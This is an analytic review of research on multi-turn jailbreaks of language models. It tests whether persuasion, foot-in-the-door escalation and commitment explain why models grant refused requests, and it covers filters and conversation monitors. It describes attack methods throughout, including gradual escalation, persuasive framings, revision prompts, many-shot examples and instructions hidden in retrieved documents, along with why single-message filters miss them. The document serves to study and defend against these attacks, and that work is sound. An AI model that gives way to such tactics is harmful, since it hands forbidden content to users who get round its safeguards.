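Earlier turns and persuasive wording can both make a model more likely to grant a request it usually refuses. There is much less evidence that this happens because of commitment or persuasion as psychologists understand them. Of the four predictions drawn from research on people, only the first, that small early requests matter, has clear experimental support. Even the effect of those requests seems to depend on how closely they resemble the later one.

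### Persuasive and neutral versions of the same request

Most multi-turn attacks combine so many parts that it is hard to tell how much any one part contributes to their success. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment with pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they used a particular principle of persuasion. They tested seven principles from the work of Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper.

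The target model was GPT-4o mini. One request asked it to call the user a jerk, and the other asked how to make a regulated drug. For each combination of request and principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive version and a control version and ran each 1,000 times, making 28,000 conversations in all. A language model judged whether the target had complied. GPT-4o mini complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

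The table shows the results for the insult.

| Principle | Difference between the two versions | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether a famous AI developer or someone who knew nothing about AI had recommended the model | 31.9% | 72.4% |
| Commitment | Whether the user first asked for a milder insult | 18.8% | 100.0% |
| Liking | Whether the user praised the model or praised humans | 28.3% | 49.6% |
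| Reciprocity | Whether the user claimed to have put a lot of time or a little into helping the model | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Scarcity | Whether the model had 60 seconds to help or unlimited time | 13.2% | 85.1% |
| Social proof | Whether 92% or 8% of other models had supposedly agreed | 90.4% | 95.8% |
| Unity | Whether the user said the model felt like family | 2.1% | 46.5% |

Every principle raised compliance, but the rest of the wording mattered at least as much. All seven controls asked for the same insult, yet compliance ranged from 2.1% to 90.4%, a wider gap than any principle produced. The highest rate came from a message saying that only 8% of other models had agreed, which should have discouraged a model that follows the crowd. The model complied almost five times as often as with a plain request, perhaps because the message also said that the request was for a study.

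The 1,000 conversations behind each figure all used the same wording, so they give a precise estimate for that wording but not for other ways of expressing the same principle. Meincke and colleagues say that even minor changes to the wording might work less well, and they warn against using the results to rank the principles. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from about 39 percentage points to 28. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed.

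### What did the milder insult do?

In the commitment version, the user first asked the model to call him a bozo. After it did, he asked it to call him a jerk, and it complied in all 1,000 conversations. This is the simplest form of a foot-in-the-door sequence, and the result supports the first prediction.

The effect is far larger in the model than in people. The rise from 18.8% to 100% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 between receiving the first request and granting the second, whereas the meta-analyses of human studies found correlations of about 0.17 and 0.21. If the model had only picked up a human tendency from human text, we would expect its correlation to be closer to these, so something else is probably adding to the effect.

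The control may have been too different from the persuasive version. It consisted of the final request alone, while the persuasive version also had an earlier turn, an insult, and a reply containing almost the exact sentence that the model had to produce next. Any of these might have raised compliance.

The scarcity control happens to help separate them. The user first asked for help with an unspecified task, saying there was no hurry, and the model agreed to do its best. The user then asked for the insult in the same words as in the commitment control. The model complied 13.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the request alone, so neither an earlier turn nor a general promise to help was enough to raise compliance.

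This comparison is also a rough test of low-balling. The model had agreed to help before it knew what the task was, but it was no more likely to do the task. But Meincke and colleagues didn't set out to test low-balling, and the remark about unlimited time may have affected the result.

Jordan found that a single factual question made models less compliant, which also suggests that an earlier turn helps most when the model has already done something similar to what the user wants. Self-perception theory can explain this, since insulting someone is better evidence of a willingness to insult than promising to help is. But the model may just be repeating a sentence pattern it used in the earlier turn.

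An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing the first request. Suppose the user first asks for a rude review of his poem and then asks the model to call him a jerk. The review should make the insult more likely if the model has come to act as though it doesn't mind being rude, but should have much less effect if the model is copying a sentence.

In real attacks, early answers may give the user clues for later questions. The insult experiment rules out this explanation for its jump to 100%, because being called a bozo gives the user no information that would help him get called a jerk, and his second message was the same in every conversation. This is the best evidence for the fourth prediction, that commitment works independently of such information, although copying would produce the same result.

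### Do newer models respond in the same way?

Meincke and colleagues now describe the 2025 study as preliminary. In an accompanying pilot, they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, a larger model, with 49 combinations of principle and request. GPT-4o always complied with the control prompt in 12 combinations and never complied with either the control or the persuasion prompt in 10. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Over all 49 combinations, the average rise would be at most about 6 points, because compliance couldn't rise in the first 12 and didn't in the next 10.

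In a later, larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. The requests asked how to make six regulated substances, which the researchers chose so that models would neither always refuse nor always comply. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

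Commitment again had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, reported the smaller overall effect as good news because it suggests that newer models are harder to sway. That may well be true, but the requests and scoring also changed between the two studies, so comparing them doesn't show how much resistance improved.

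In Meincke and colleagues' example, the commitment control is again the final request alone. If the other commitment controls had the same form, a plain request worked 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts based on authority (35%), liking (26%), reciprocity (31%) or unity (45%). Several of these prompts put the request into an invented scene, which may have made the models more likely to refuse. A persuasive prompt can therefore work more often than its own control but less often than a plain request.

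The 2026 study also offers a little evidence on the third prediction, that a recognised tactic loses force. The models sometimes identified a tactic in their reasoning. One, for example, wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". That remark came from a test of liking, which tied with reciprocity for the smallest effect of any principle, raising compliance by 7 points.

But a model that is about to refuse may be more likely to generate a reason for refusing, and flattery is an easy one to identify. The recognition would then be a sign of the refusal rather than its cause. Either way, reasoning didn't make these models immune, since persuasion still raised compliance overall.

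Meincke and colleagues suggest, without claiming to know, that persuasion works on language models because the models have learned from human text which replies tend to follow appeals to authority, favours or earlier commitments. On this account, human psychology matters mainly because it shaped that text.

### Removing parts of a gradual attack

Unlike a one-sentence insult, a real multi-turn jailbreak may take a dozen turns. Weng and colleagues ran an ablation to test which parts of their longer attack mattered, removing parts and rerunning the attack on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench.

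The table shows the success rate with both steps that can follow a refusal (intermediate requests and revised answers), with intermediate requests only, and with neither.

| Version of the attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Qwen-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 98% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| No revised answers | 63% | 91% | 75% | 81% |
| No revised answers or intermediate requests | 59% | 75% | 76% | 80% |

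The intermediate requests are the part closest to the foot-in-the-door technique, because they make the steps smaller. They raised success from 75% to 91% on Llama-3.1-8B. On the other three models, the change was between −1 and 4 points, which is well within the variation expected by chance with 100 requests.

The revised answers mattered more on those three models. On Llama-3-8B, they raised success from 63% to 98%. To get a revision, the attacker tells the target that its last answer doesn't match the question and encourages it to stay consistent with the conversation. This is the attack's most direct appeal to consistency, so the result seems to support commitment theory.

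However, the same message asks again for something the target held back. To test whether the appeal to consistency matters, the researchers would have to compare this message with one that asks just as firmly for a fuller answer but doesn't mention consistency.

Weng and colleagues also removed the revision step while keeping its prompt. The success rate on Llama-3-8B was then 79%, 16 points higher than with neither component. This difference is hard to interpret because their algorithm uses the prompt only within the revision step, although they treat the two as separate components.

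All of these versions kept the graded series, so the 59% to 80% that remained could come from the gradual escalation, the wording of the final request, or both. We therefore learn more from the ablations about what the attack does after a refusal than about the value of starting small.

A test that varied the number of steps comes closer to answering this question. The attack succeeded more often as the researchers divided the route to the forbidden request into more levels, but the gains stopped at about 9 levels on some models and 12 on others. Commitment theory can explain the rise, since more levels mean smaller steps. But each level also adds a turn, more text on the topic and another chance to recover from a refusal, and these could explain it too.

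### Early steps and late steps

Weng and colleagues next kept only part of the history. One version used the last few requests in the series, and the other used the first few followed by the final request. With four requests, for example, the first version used levels 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the second used levels 1, 2, 3 and 12. The later steps contributed more to success, and the early ones alone were not enough.

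In the bookshop example, this would mean that asking about the mood of the last chapter before asking for the ending works better than asking about the genre first, and that the friendly opening adds little.

This fits poorly with the idea that a small harmless favour starts a process that later requests continue. Freedman and Fraser's participants went straight from a small sign to a very large one, while the attack seems to need a much more gradual escalation.

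The result is still consistent with commitment theory. A request at level 11 is smaller than the final one, so granting it could count as a commitment. Burger's review of the human studies also found a stronger effect when the second request continued the first. But the replies at level 11 are also the most similar to the forbidden content, so late steps could matter because of commitment or because of this similarity.

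The early steps may also have helped in a way this test would not detect. The researchers took the late requests and replies from complete conversations, so the target had written those replies with the early turns in its context. Deleting the early turns afterwards doesn't undo their influence on the replies. The replay experiments by Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by having the target write new replies, and much of the history still proved unnecessary.

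### Commitments that another model made

The second prediction is that a model's own act should affect it more than someone else's. Weng and colleagues came close to testing this when they took conversation histories from one model and presented them to other models as those models' own.

These borrowed histories worked fairly well. Those from Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 76% of requests to Mistral-7B, 74% to Qwen-2-7B and 70% to GPT-4o-mini. The success rate of histories from GPT-4o-mini ranged from 64% on Qwen-1.5-7B to 85% on Mistral-7B. When the attack adapted to each of these models, it succeeded on 94% to 96% of requests.

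The attack can therefore succeed even if the model didn't write the earlier answers. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary dissonance theory, in which discomfort follows from something the person has actually done. Bem's self-perception theory fits better, because a chat model can only infer its past behaviour from the record of the conversation, as an outside observer would. It has no memory of whether it wrote the replies.

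With borrowed histories, the attack could not adapt. If the receiving model refused, the attack could not supply a new intermediate request or a revised answer. The lower success rates therefore don't show that genuine commitments are stronger.

The experiment also does not show that it matters who appears to have written the answers, because the history always presented them as the target's own. Testing the second prediction still requires a comparison that attributes the same text to someone else.

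### Did the target's resistance weaken?

Weng and colleagues describe the target as gradually corrupting itself. As evidence, they report that the average harmfulness of its replies, as rated by GPT-4o, rose from 2.32 out of 5 on the first request to 4.23 on the twelfth. They interpret the rise as a sign that the target's safety training weakens as the conversation goes on.

The requests also became more harmful by design, so the scores would rise even if the target's willingness to help never changed. For example, a bookshop assistant that answered every question equally openly would still reveal more of the plot, and so score higher, if its twelfth question was about the ending and an earlier one was about the genre.

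The history also leaves out refusals. If the target had refused several questions at level 10 before answering one, the scores would include the answer but not the refusals. The scores could then keep rising while the target became harder to persuade.

A fairer test would be to ask the same question at different points in different conversations and compare how often the target answers it. The question would need to be clear without the earlier turns. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of this effect is preliminary and leave the reason for it to future work.

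### Which tactics opened the way?

PsychJail let its attacker choose among 40 named persuasion techniques at every turn. The attacker's first message succeeded on 63% to 71% of requests, before the target had done anything to stay consistent with. The second turn added 11 to 28 percentage points, and the third added less than 3.

Feng and colleagues counted how often the attacker was using each technique when an attack first succeeded. Commitment and relational techniques, a group that includes foot-in-the-door, public commitment and asking for a favour, accounted for at most 2.5% of successes on three of the four targets. On the fourth, Mistral-7B, they accounted for 7.8%.

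The Mistral figure is 30 out of 383 successes. The paper's success rate for that model implies more than 500 successes, which would make the share about 6%. Either way, commitment played a small part in this attack.

This doesn't mean that the models resist commitment. The reward fell sharply after the first turn, so training did little to reinforce a technique that needs a small request before the real one. An attacker that got the same reward for succeeding at turn 5 as at turn 1 might have used foot-in-the-door far more often.

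Storytelling and logical appeals did better. Feng and colleagues calculated how often each technique led directly to success when the attacker used it on a target that hadn't yet complied. Storytelling succeeded 63% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 47% on Gemma-2-9B and 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, logical appeals succeeded 53% of the time, while appeals to shared values succeeded only 2% of the time.

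They conjecture psychological profiles for the models from these patterns, describing Llama-3.1-8B as a "rationalist", for instance, and Mistral-7B as broadly persuadable. They say the percentages are observational because the attacker chose when to use each technique. If it saved a technique for later turns, that technique would mostly face the harder requests. Storytelling is also ambiguous because a story can both persuade a reader and disguise a request as fiction.

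TROJail is a better comparison for judging how much the list of techniques contributed, because it is also trained over whole conversations but has no such list. PsychJail's success rate averaged 87.29% and TROJail's 86.23%. PsychJail did better in eight of the twelve combinations of target and test set, and TROJail did better in the other four. The one-point lead suggests that the psychology added little to the success rate, although the named techniques do make the attack easier to analyse.

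Feng and colleagues nevertheless attribute PsychJail's gains to its psychological design, based mainly on an ablation against Qwen2.5-7B. The full attack succeeded on 93.0% of requests. When the success reward no longer required a properly formatted assessment of the target at every turn, the rate fell to 87.7%.

They treat the 5.3-point drop as the Persuasion Knowledge Model's contribution. But the condition checked only the format, so a completely wrong assessment of the target would have passed. Removing a separate reward for correct formatting, which has no psychological content, lowered the rate even more, to 84.4%.

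The largest drop, to 66.5%, came from leaving out the example conversations that taught the attacker the format and the names of the techniques. Feng and colleagues attributed this mainly to formatting failures, which wasted much of the early training. A more direct test of the psychology would keep the format but replace the 40 techniques with neutral options, such as "short message" and "long message". If the trained attacker did just as well, the psychological theory behind the techniques would not explain its success.

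### Removing families of tactics from BLUEPRINT

Chen and colleagues removed psychological content from BLUEPRINT by leaving out one of its five families of factors at a time. Each time, they repeated the whole search on the same 80 requests with one target, GLM-4.7. In a separate run, they kept the factors but removed the invented situation.

| What they removed | Successes out of 80 | Success rate |
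|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 75.0% |
| Task and capability | 45 | 56.2% |
| Reward (gain) | 46 | 57.5% |
| Invented situation | 55 | 68.8% |
| Relational | 57 | 71.2% |
| Pressure | 57 | 71.2% |
| Legitimacy and norms | 62 | 77.5% |

Concrete task framing and the prospect of gain mattered most. The techniques in the task family mainly make a request clear, limited and practical, which is hardly persuasion. Removing the pressure family, which includes commitment and consistency as well as cognitive dissonance, led to only three fewer successes.

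A difference that small could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the full attack runs from 64.5% to 83.2%. In a separate experiment on defences, BLUEPRINT scored 70.0% on GLM-4.7 with no defence, 5 points below its main result. The drops for the relational and pressure families are smaller than 5 points, and the drop for the invented situation is only slightly larger. Chen and colleagues suggest that some appeals to legitimacy may backfire, but their evidence from this ablation is a gain of two successes.

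The drops for the task and gain families are more convincing. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as either would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds because the researchers tried six removals.

The families also don't fully isolate commitment. The task family includes a factor that shrinks the request to what Chen and colleagues call a "micro-commitment", which seems similar to the foot-in-the-door technique. Removing the pressure family leaves that factor in place, but removing the task family removes it along with four others. Some of the 15 lost successes may therefore have depended on making requests smaller rather than clearer.

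The result for gain may not apply to other models. In the first two turns, appeals to gain were associated with more success on GLM-4.7 but less on GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The result also doesn't obviously match prospect theory, which inspired the factor and is best known for the finding that people give more weight to losses than to equal gains. On GLM-4.7, removing gain alone reduced successes by 14, while removing loss together with three other factors reduced them by three.

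Chen and colleagues also looked at conversations in which the attacker changed tactics after a reply scored 1 or 2 out of 5. Switching to the task family was the only change associated with higher scores on all three resistant targets. But there were only 43 such switches, and a low score has more room to rise than to fall. On GPT-OSS-120B, only about a third of the switches from pressure or gain led to a higher score.

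These records can be misleading even about the same model. On GLM-4.7, conversations that used legitimacy at the third turn had a success rate 37 points higher than those that didn't, yet removing legitimacy from the whole attack did not lower its success rate. Conversations that used pressure at the fourth turn had a success rate 32 points higher, but the attack had only three fewer successes without pressure. The attacker may have used these tactics mostly when the conversation was already going well.

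Besides their general caution about cause and effect, Chen and colleagues point out that the factors overlap and that the search can replace a missing factor with a similar one. For example, an attacker who can't appeal to an earlier commitment can still say that the task is nearly finished. The ablation therefore measures how well the attack works without a family of factors, which may understate how much that family contributes when it is available.

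## What else could explain why a model gives way over several turns?

Every turn of a gradual attack adds text to the target model's input, and that text can change the model's next reply without anything like commitment. This could happen in at least five ways. One attack may depend on several of them, but each should lead to different results when an experimenter changes one part of the conversation. The table gives a test of each for the bookshop's assistant.

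| Explanation | Why the assistant would reveal the ending | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern continuation | Every earlier question got an answer, so another answer fits | Fill the history with answered questions about other novels |
| Similarity to its own replies | The history already contains replies much like the forbidden one | Keep the questions but hide the earlier answers |
| Gaps in safety training | Training taught it to refuse single, explicit requests | Train it on long conversations that end in a refusal |
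| Harmless-looking steps | No message looks like a request for the ending | Keep the history but ask for the ending in plain words |
| Useful information | Earlier answers contain most of what the last one needs | Supply the same facts in one message, as notes from a review |

### Continuing a pattern

A language model can learn a task from examples in its input, without further training. After several English sentences, each with a French translation, it will usually translate the next one. This is called in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, uses it against safety training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) explains that the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering questions it should refuse, then adds a new question. With enough examples, the model answers that question too.

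Anil and colleagues measured how the probability p of the forbidden reply depends on the number of examples n. They found that its negative logarithm follows a power law, which in its simplest form is

−ln p(n) ≈ C · n^(−α),

where C and α are positive constants fitted to the data. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power-law relationship on Llama-3.1-8B. To see the shape of the curve, suppose that α is 0.5 and that four examples give the forbidden reply a probability of 1%. Sixteen examples would raise it to 10%, 64 to 32%, and 256 to 56%.

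Commitment can't easily explain why many-shot attacks work, because the attacker wrote all the examples and the target had done nothing beforehand. But many-shot attacks use far more examples than a multi-turn jailbreak has turns, so if pattern continuation explains both, each turn must have a much larger effect than one many-shot example. That is plausible, since the turns are about the same topic as the final request and get closer to it, and late steps mattered most in the attack by Weng and colleagues.

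The question-and-answer pattern alone is probably not enough to make a model give way in a short conversation, since a single factual question had the opposite effect in Jordan's tests.

### Safety training on single messages

Safety training may not generalize to requests unlike its examples. If nearly all the harmful examples are single, explicit requests, a model may learn to refuse those but not a question that is harmful only because of earlier turns.

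Some evidence for this comes from circuit breakers, an extra round of training that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. It alters how the model internally processes harmful text so that the model stops generating it. The training examples were single prompts with their replies. Zou and colleagues reported that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded against the resulting model only 3.8% of the time on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against the same model, only slightly fewer than against the original.

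Circuit breakers were apparently much less effective against Crescendo than against the single-turn attacks, although the comparison isn't matched. Crescendo had up to ten turns and ten retries, and the automatic judge sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a success.

However, Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that successful Crescendo conversations generally still worked when they pasted each one, up to the last question, into a single user message. The training may therefore have missed text in which a harmful request follows from harmless material, whether in one message or several, rather than long conversations in particular. To test this, developers could train one model on conversations and another on the same conversations pasted into single messages, and then attack both.

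### Harmless steps and helpful answers

A model may give way because the later requests are less explicit. By turn 4, the bookshop user can ask which relative the detective was sorry to arrest. The assistant needs the earlier turns to understand that question, and a safety mechanism that responds mainly to explicit requests has little to detect in it. If this is why the attack works, the assistant should refuse again when the user asks for the ending in plain words after the same history. Russinovich and colleagues got that result in their small swear-word test.

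The earlier answers might also make the task easier for the model. A model that can't produce a complete forbidden answer from scratch might still assemble one from parts it has already written. The attack then overcomes a lack of ability as well as a refusal, and a judgment based only on the final reply can't separate the two effects.

Pasting the facts into one message tests this only with a suitable control. The experimenter would need a second set of notes about the novel that is just as long but contains nothing relevant to the ending. If both sets made the assistant equally likely to reveal the ending, the useful facts would not be the reason.

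### How to find a direction for "harmful"

Some researchers have looked inside models to see what changes during an attack. A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B. They can treat this list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and look for directions that correspond to concepts.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method. The researcher runs the model on prompts that it should refuse and on harmless prompts, records the numbers at the same position in each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

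r = mean(x for prompts to refuse) − mean(x for harmless prompts).

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If requests for an ending average (5, 2) and questions about genre average (1, 2), then the difference r is (4, 0), and only the first number matters. A new question at (4, 7) is therefore closer to the requests for an ending, because 4 is closer to 5 than to 1.

After scaling the direction r to length 1, researchers can also add a multiple of it to x to encourage refusal, or remove the part of x that lies along r by replacing x with x − (x · r)r.

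What a direction represents depends on the prompts that go into the two averages. Contrasting harmful with harmless requests gives a direction for "harmful", while contrasting refused with answered requests gives one for "refusal". These directions can be quite different. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which studies attacks that write the start of the target's reply, found a cosine of 0.06 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

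Neither direction predicted refusals well in that study. The refusal direction scored 0.648 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the harm direction scored 0.640. A detector that used all the numbers scored about 0.12 higher, although this estimate is imprecise because it rests on 70 examples. The signal for refusal therefore seems to be spread over many directions, and movement along any one of them captures only part of it.

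### What changes inside the model during an attack?

Instead of using a single direction, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a model's internal representations of harmful replies from those of harmless ones. They trained it on single-turn examples, and it was more than 99% accurate on examples not used in training. They then applied it to the final replies from five successful Crescendo attacks on Llama-3-8B and its circuit-breaker version.

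The researchers kept each final reply word for word and varied how many of the preceding turns the model read before it. The classifier usually marked a much larger share of the reply as harmful when the model read only the last question than when it read one more turn. Adding more turns tended to lower the share further. With the whole conversation included, the reply looked more harmless than harmful. When the forbidden request replaced the conversation, the share marked as harmful rose considerably.

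These results fit the idea that harmless-looking steps keep the model from treating its own output as harmful. Two further tests examined the role of the model's earlier replies.

In one experiment, researchers prevented the target model's earlier replies from influencing its final one but left the user's messages in place. In some conversations the final reply then looked more harmful, so the earlier replies had been part of the reason it looked harmless. In others the change was much smaller, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages mattered more there.

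The other test used the pasted version, which had no marker identifying the earlier answers as the target's own. The classifier gave nearly the same readings as it did for the real conversation. This is evidence against a commitment effect that depends on the model recognising its own acts. It doesn't favour any one alternative, because the pasted version keeps the pattern of answers, the harmless steps and the information.

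The sample was only five conversations, all successful attacks of one type. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that the classifier may be responding to some difference other than harmfulness, since it was trained on single-turn examples. A useful control would be to put an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length before the same reply. If the classifier then rated the reply just as harmless, the length of the input might explain the result.

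Husieva and Alvarez (2026) concluded in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm, which seems to conflict with the conclusion above. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and computed directions that separate attack conversations from harmless dialogues on matching topics. The two kinds of conversation became easier to tell apart in later turns, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack.

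Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's messages, and their best direction came from multi-turn conversations, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the target's reply with a classifier trained only on single-turn examples. Both findings could be right if the model represents growing harm differently from the harm in a blunt request. This would fit the account based on gaps in safety training, since a refusal mechanism trained on blunt requests might not recognize the growing harm.

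Husieva and Alvarez also found that directions for harm were only weakly aligned with a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a rough stand-in for refusal. A model could therefore represent a conversation as harmful and still answer. But later messages in an attack are often more explicit, so they would be easier to classify even if the model didn't use the difference. They didn't test what causes the model to comply.

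Their results are also relevant to whether each step looks harmless alone. Harm was generally harder to detect when the model read only the current message, or when they compressed the conversation into a single message. In the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, pasting the conversation into one message made almost no difference. Turn boundaries may therefore affect how a model represents a request even when they have little effect on how it represents its reply.

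A similar study, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), found that the harmful examples in a many-shot attack move the model's representation of the final question away from the region associated with refusal. How far it moves depends on the number of examples. The paper compares this shift to fine-tuning, except that the shift comes from the input and the model's parameters stay the same.

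All these measurements assume that a direction or region keeps its meaning throughout a conversation, but it may not. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a statement could register as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. If directions for harm change in the same way, a low score on one of them late in a conversation may not mean that the model represents the reply as harmless.

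The results also may not carry over to models that reason before answering. According to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), refusal in those models depends on the written reasoning as well as internal representations. When researchers changed the representations but kept the reasoning fixed, the reasoning partly counteracted the change.

### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a closer human parallel in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had GPT-4o write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin or, as a control, an essay about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four questions, relying on its broad knowledge. In 150 conversations, its ratings moved strongly in the direction of its essay.

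Lehr and colleagues recognised that the shift might be carry-over, in which positive text makes more positive text likely, so they ran 900 further conversations and varied how they asked for the essay. In half of them, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular kind of essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to them. Dissonance theory predicts a larger shift after a free choice, and they argued that carry-over does not predict this difference.

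The table shows the average rating in each group, in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative groups was 2.32 with a choice and 1.76 under orders, about three-quarters as large. Lehr and colleagues accept that carry-over may explain some of the shift, but they attribute the increase under choice to something like human consistency. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and found that differences in quality didn't explain the increase.

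In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected that the offer of a choice is also text in the model's input. Models often respond strongly to small changes in wording, so responding to the offer doesn't require a sense of self. They also repeated the first experiment in three ways, each time comparing essays the model had written with essays the user had supplied. The ratings shifted towards the essay in both cases.

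This is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't depend on authorship. But Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between orders and choice, which carry-over explains least well. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence. They also deny treating the model as a person, since they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient.

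The choice effect is harder to interpret because free choice made no difference in the large human replication by Vaidis and colleagues. GPT-4o thus fitted the classic theory better than the people in that study did. It may have learned the pattern partly from texts about how people are supposed to behave, including texts about dissonance.

### Does it matter whose answer it was?

Other experiments found that attribution does matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model was less likely to change its answer when it could see its earlier answer. This effect disappeared when the researchers said that the earlier answer came from another model. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time when it could see the earlier one and 31.3% of the time when it couldn't, which is not a significant difference.

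Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, they invented an earlier answer and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. The models were generally more influenced by answers attributed to themselves. This fits self-perception theory, as did the success of borrowed histories.

Wang and Koch also found a possible reason why small steps may work. When an argument supported a position close to the model's own, the model moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it, compared with 7% to 24% when the position was far away. People also tend to accept views near their own and reject distant ones. The pattern did not hold for factual questions, and the researchers didn't test requests that a model should refuse.

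Authorship thus mattered in two experiments but made little or no difference in the Putin essays and the pasted Crescendo conversations. The amount of text may explain this. "Your previous answer was 6" contains little more than an answer and who gave it, whereas an essay or a long conversation can also influence the next reply through its content. If length is the reason, commitment should matter least in attacks with long, detailed histories.

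The bookshop test of authorship proposed earlier could check this for jailbreaks, and two further changes to the same history would make it more informative.

| Change in the bookshop conversation | If commitment matters | If only the pattern matters |
|---|---|---|
| Present the earlier answers as another bookseller's | The ending comes out less often | Little change |
| Make the early questions optional instead of ordering the assistant to answer | It comes out more often | Little change |
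| Have the assistant withdraw its earlier answers but leave them in the history | It comes out less often | Little change |

The first two changes are most useful together, in four versions of the conversation. The earlier answers appear to be either the assistant's own or someone else's, and the request for them either offers a choice to decline or doesn't. If commitment is the cause, the assistant should produce the ending most often when the answers appear to be its own and it was free not to give them. Offering a choice might itself make the assistant more or less cautious, but that effect should be the same whoever the answers appear to come from.

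The withdrawal needs its own control, because a sentence of regret also introduces a cautious tone. The experimenter could add an equally regretful sentence about something else, such as having recommended the wrong edition. If only the withdrawal kept the model from revealing the ending, the result would be hard to explain as pattern continuation.

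## What reduces their success, and how do current models hold up?

Filters that check one message at a time do little against psychological multi-turn attacks. Training a model to assess the whole conversation before it answers works much better. On one small model, it cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. Anthropic and Google have also developed classifiers that monitor conversations with their models, though the published tests cover only a few dangerous topics. None of these defences stopped every attack, and few of the tests let attackers look for a way around the defence.

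### Why checks on single messages miss the harm

A message filter estimates how likely a single message is to be harmful and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. The filter reads only the current message q_t, while the target model also reads the conversation history H_{t−1}. If the harm comes from combining the two, the filter lacks some of the information needed to detect it.

A filter that checks only the bookshop user's question about which relative the detective was sorry to arrest can't detect that the answer is the culprit's name. If it blocked the question anyway, it would also have to block many ordinary questions about characters. *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper about a monitoring system, makes the general point that no single message in such attacks contains the harmful intent. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that an attacker can also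 hide instructions in a document that the model retrieves during the conversation, where a check on the user's prompt won't find them.

Weng and colleagues tested three filters against their foot-in-the-door attack. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 88% to 98% of requests. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered that rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. The attack still succeeded on 79% to 91% of requests with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, and on 78% to 84% with Llama Guard 3. The researchers suspect that the requests and replies became harmful too gradually for the filters to catch.

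Chen and colleagues got similar results with BLUEPRINT on GLM-4.7, where it succeeded 70.0% of the time without a defence. A guardrail that checked each prompt blocked only six prompts and lowered the rate to 67.5%, or two fewer successes out of 80. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, blocked nothing. Such a filter is useful against meaningless character strings, but BLUEPRINT's prompts are in fluent English. Their perplexity scores were between 17 and 80, below the filter's threshold of about 175.

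Paraphrasing each prompt before the target read it raised the success rate to 76.8%, though the increase may be due to chance. Paraphrasing is meant to break attacks that depend on exact wording, but an appeal to authority is still an appeal to authority when reworded. The 76.8% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 80, so that run may have left out some requests.

### Monitoring the whole conversation

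Conversation-level monitoring gives the classifier the history as well as the new message. *SpecGuard* describes several recent designs, including SafeDream, which builds up a safety estimate over the turns, and TurnGate, which looks for the earliest turn at which the answers together provide a harmful capability. In the bookshop, a monitor like SafeDream would lower its safety estimate a little with each question that narrowed down the suspects. One like TurnGate would step in when the user could work out the culprit, possibly before she asked for the ending.

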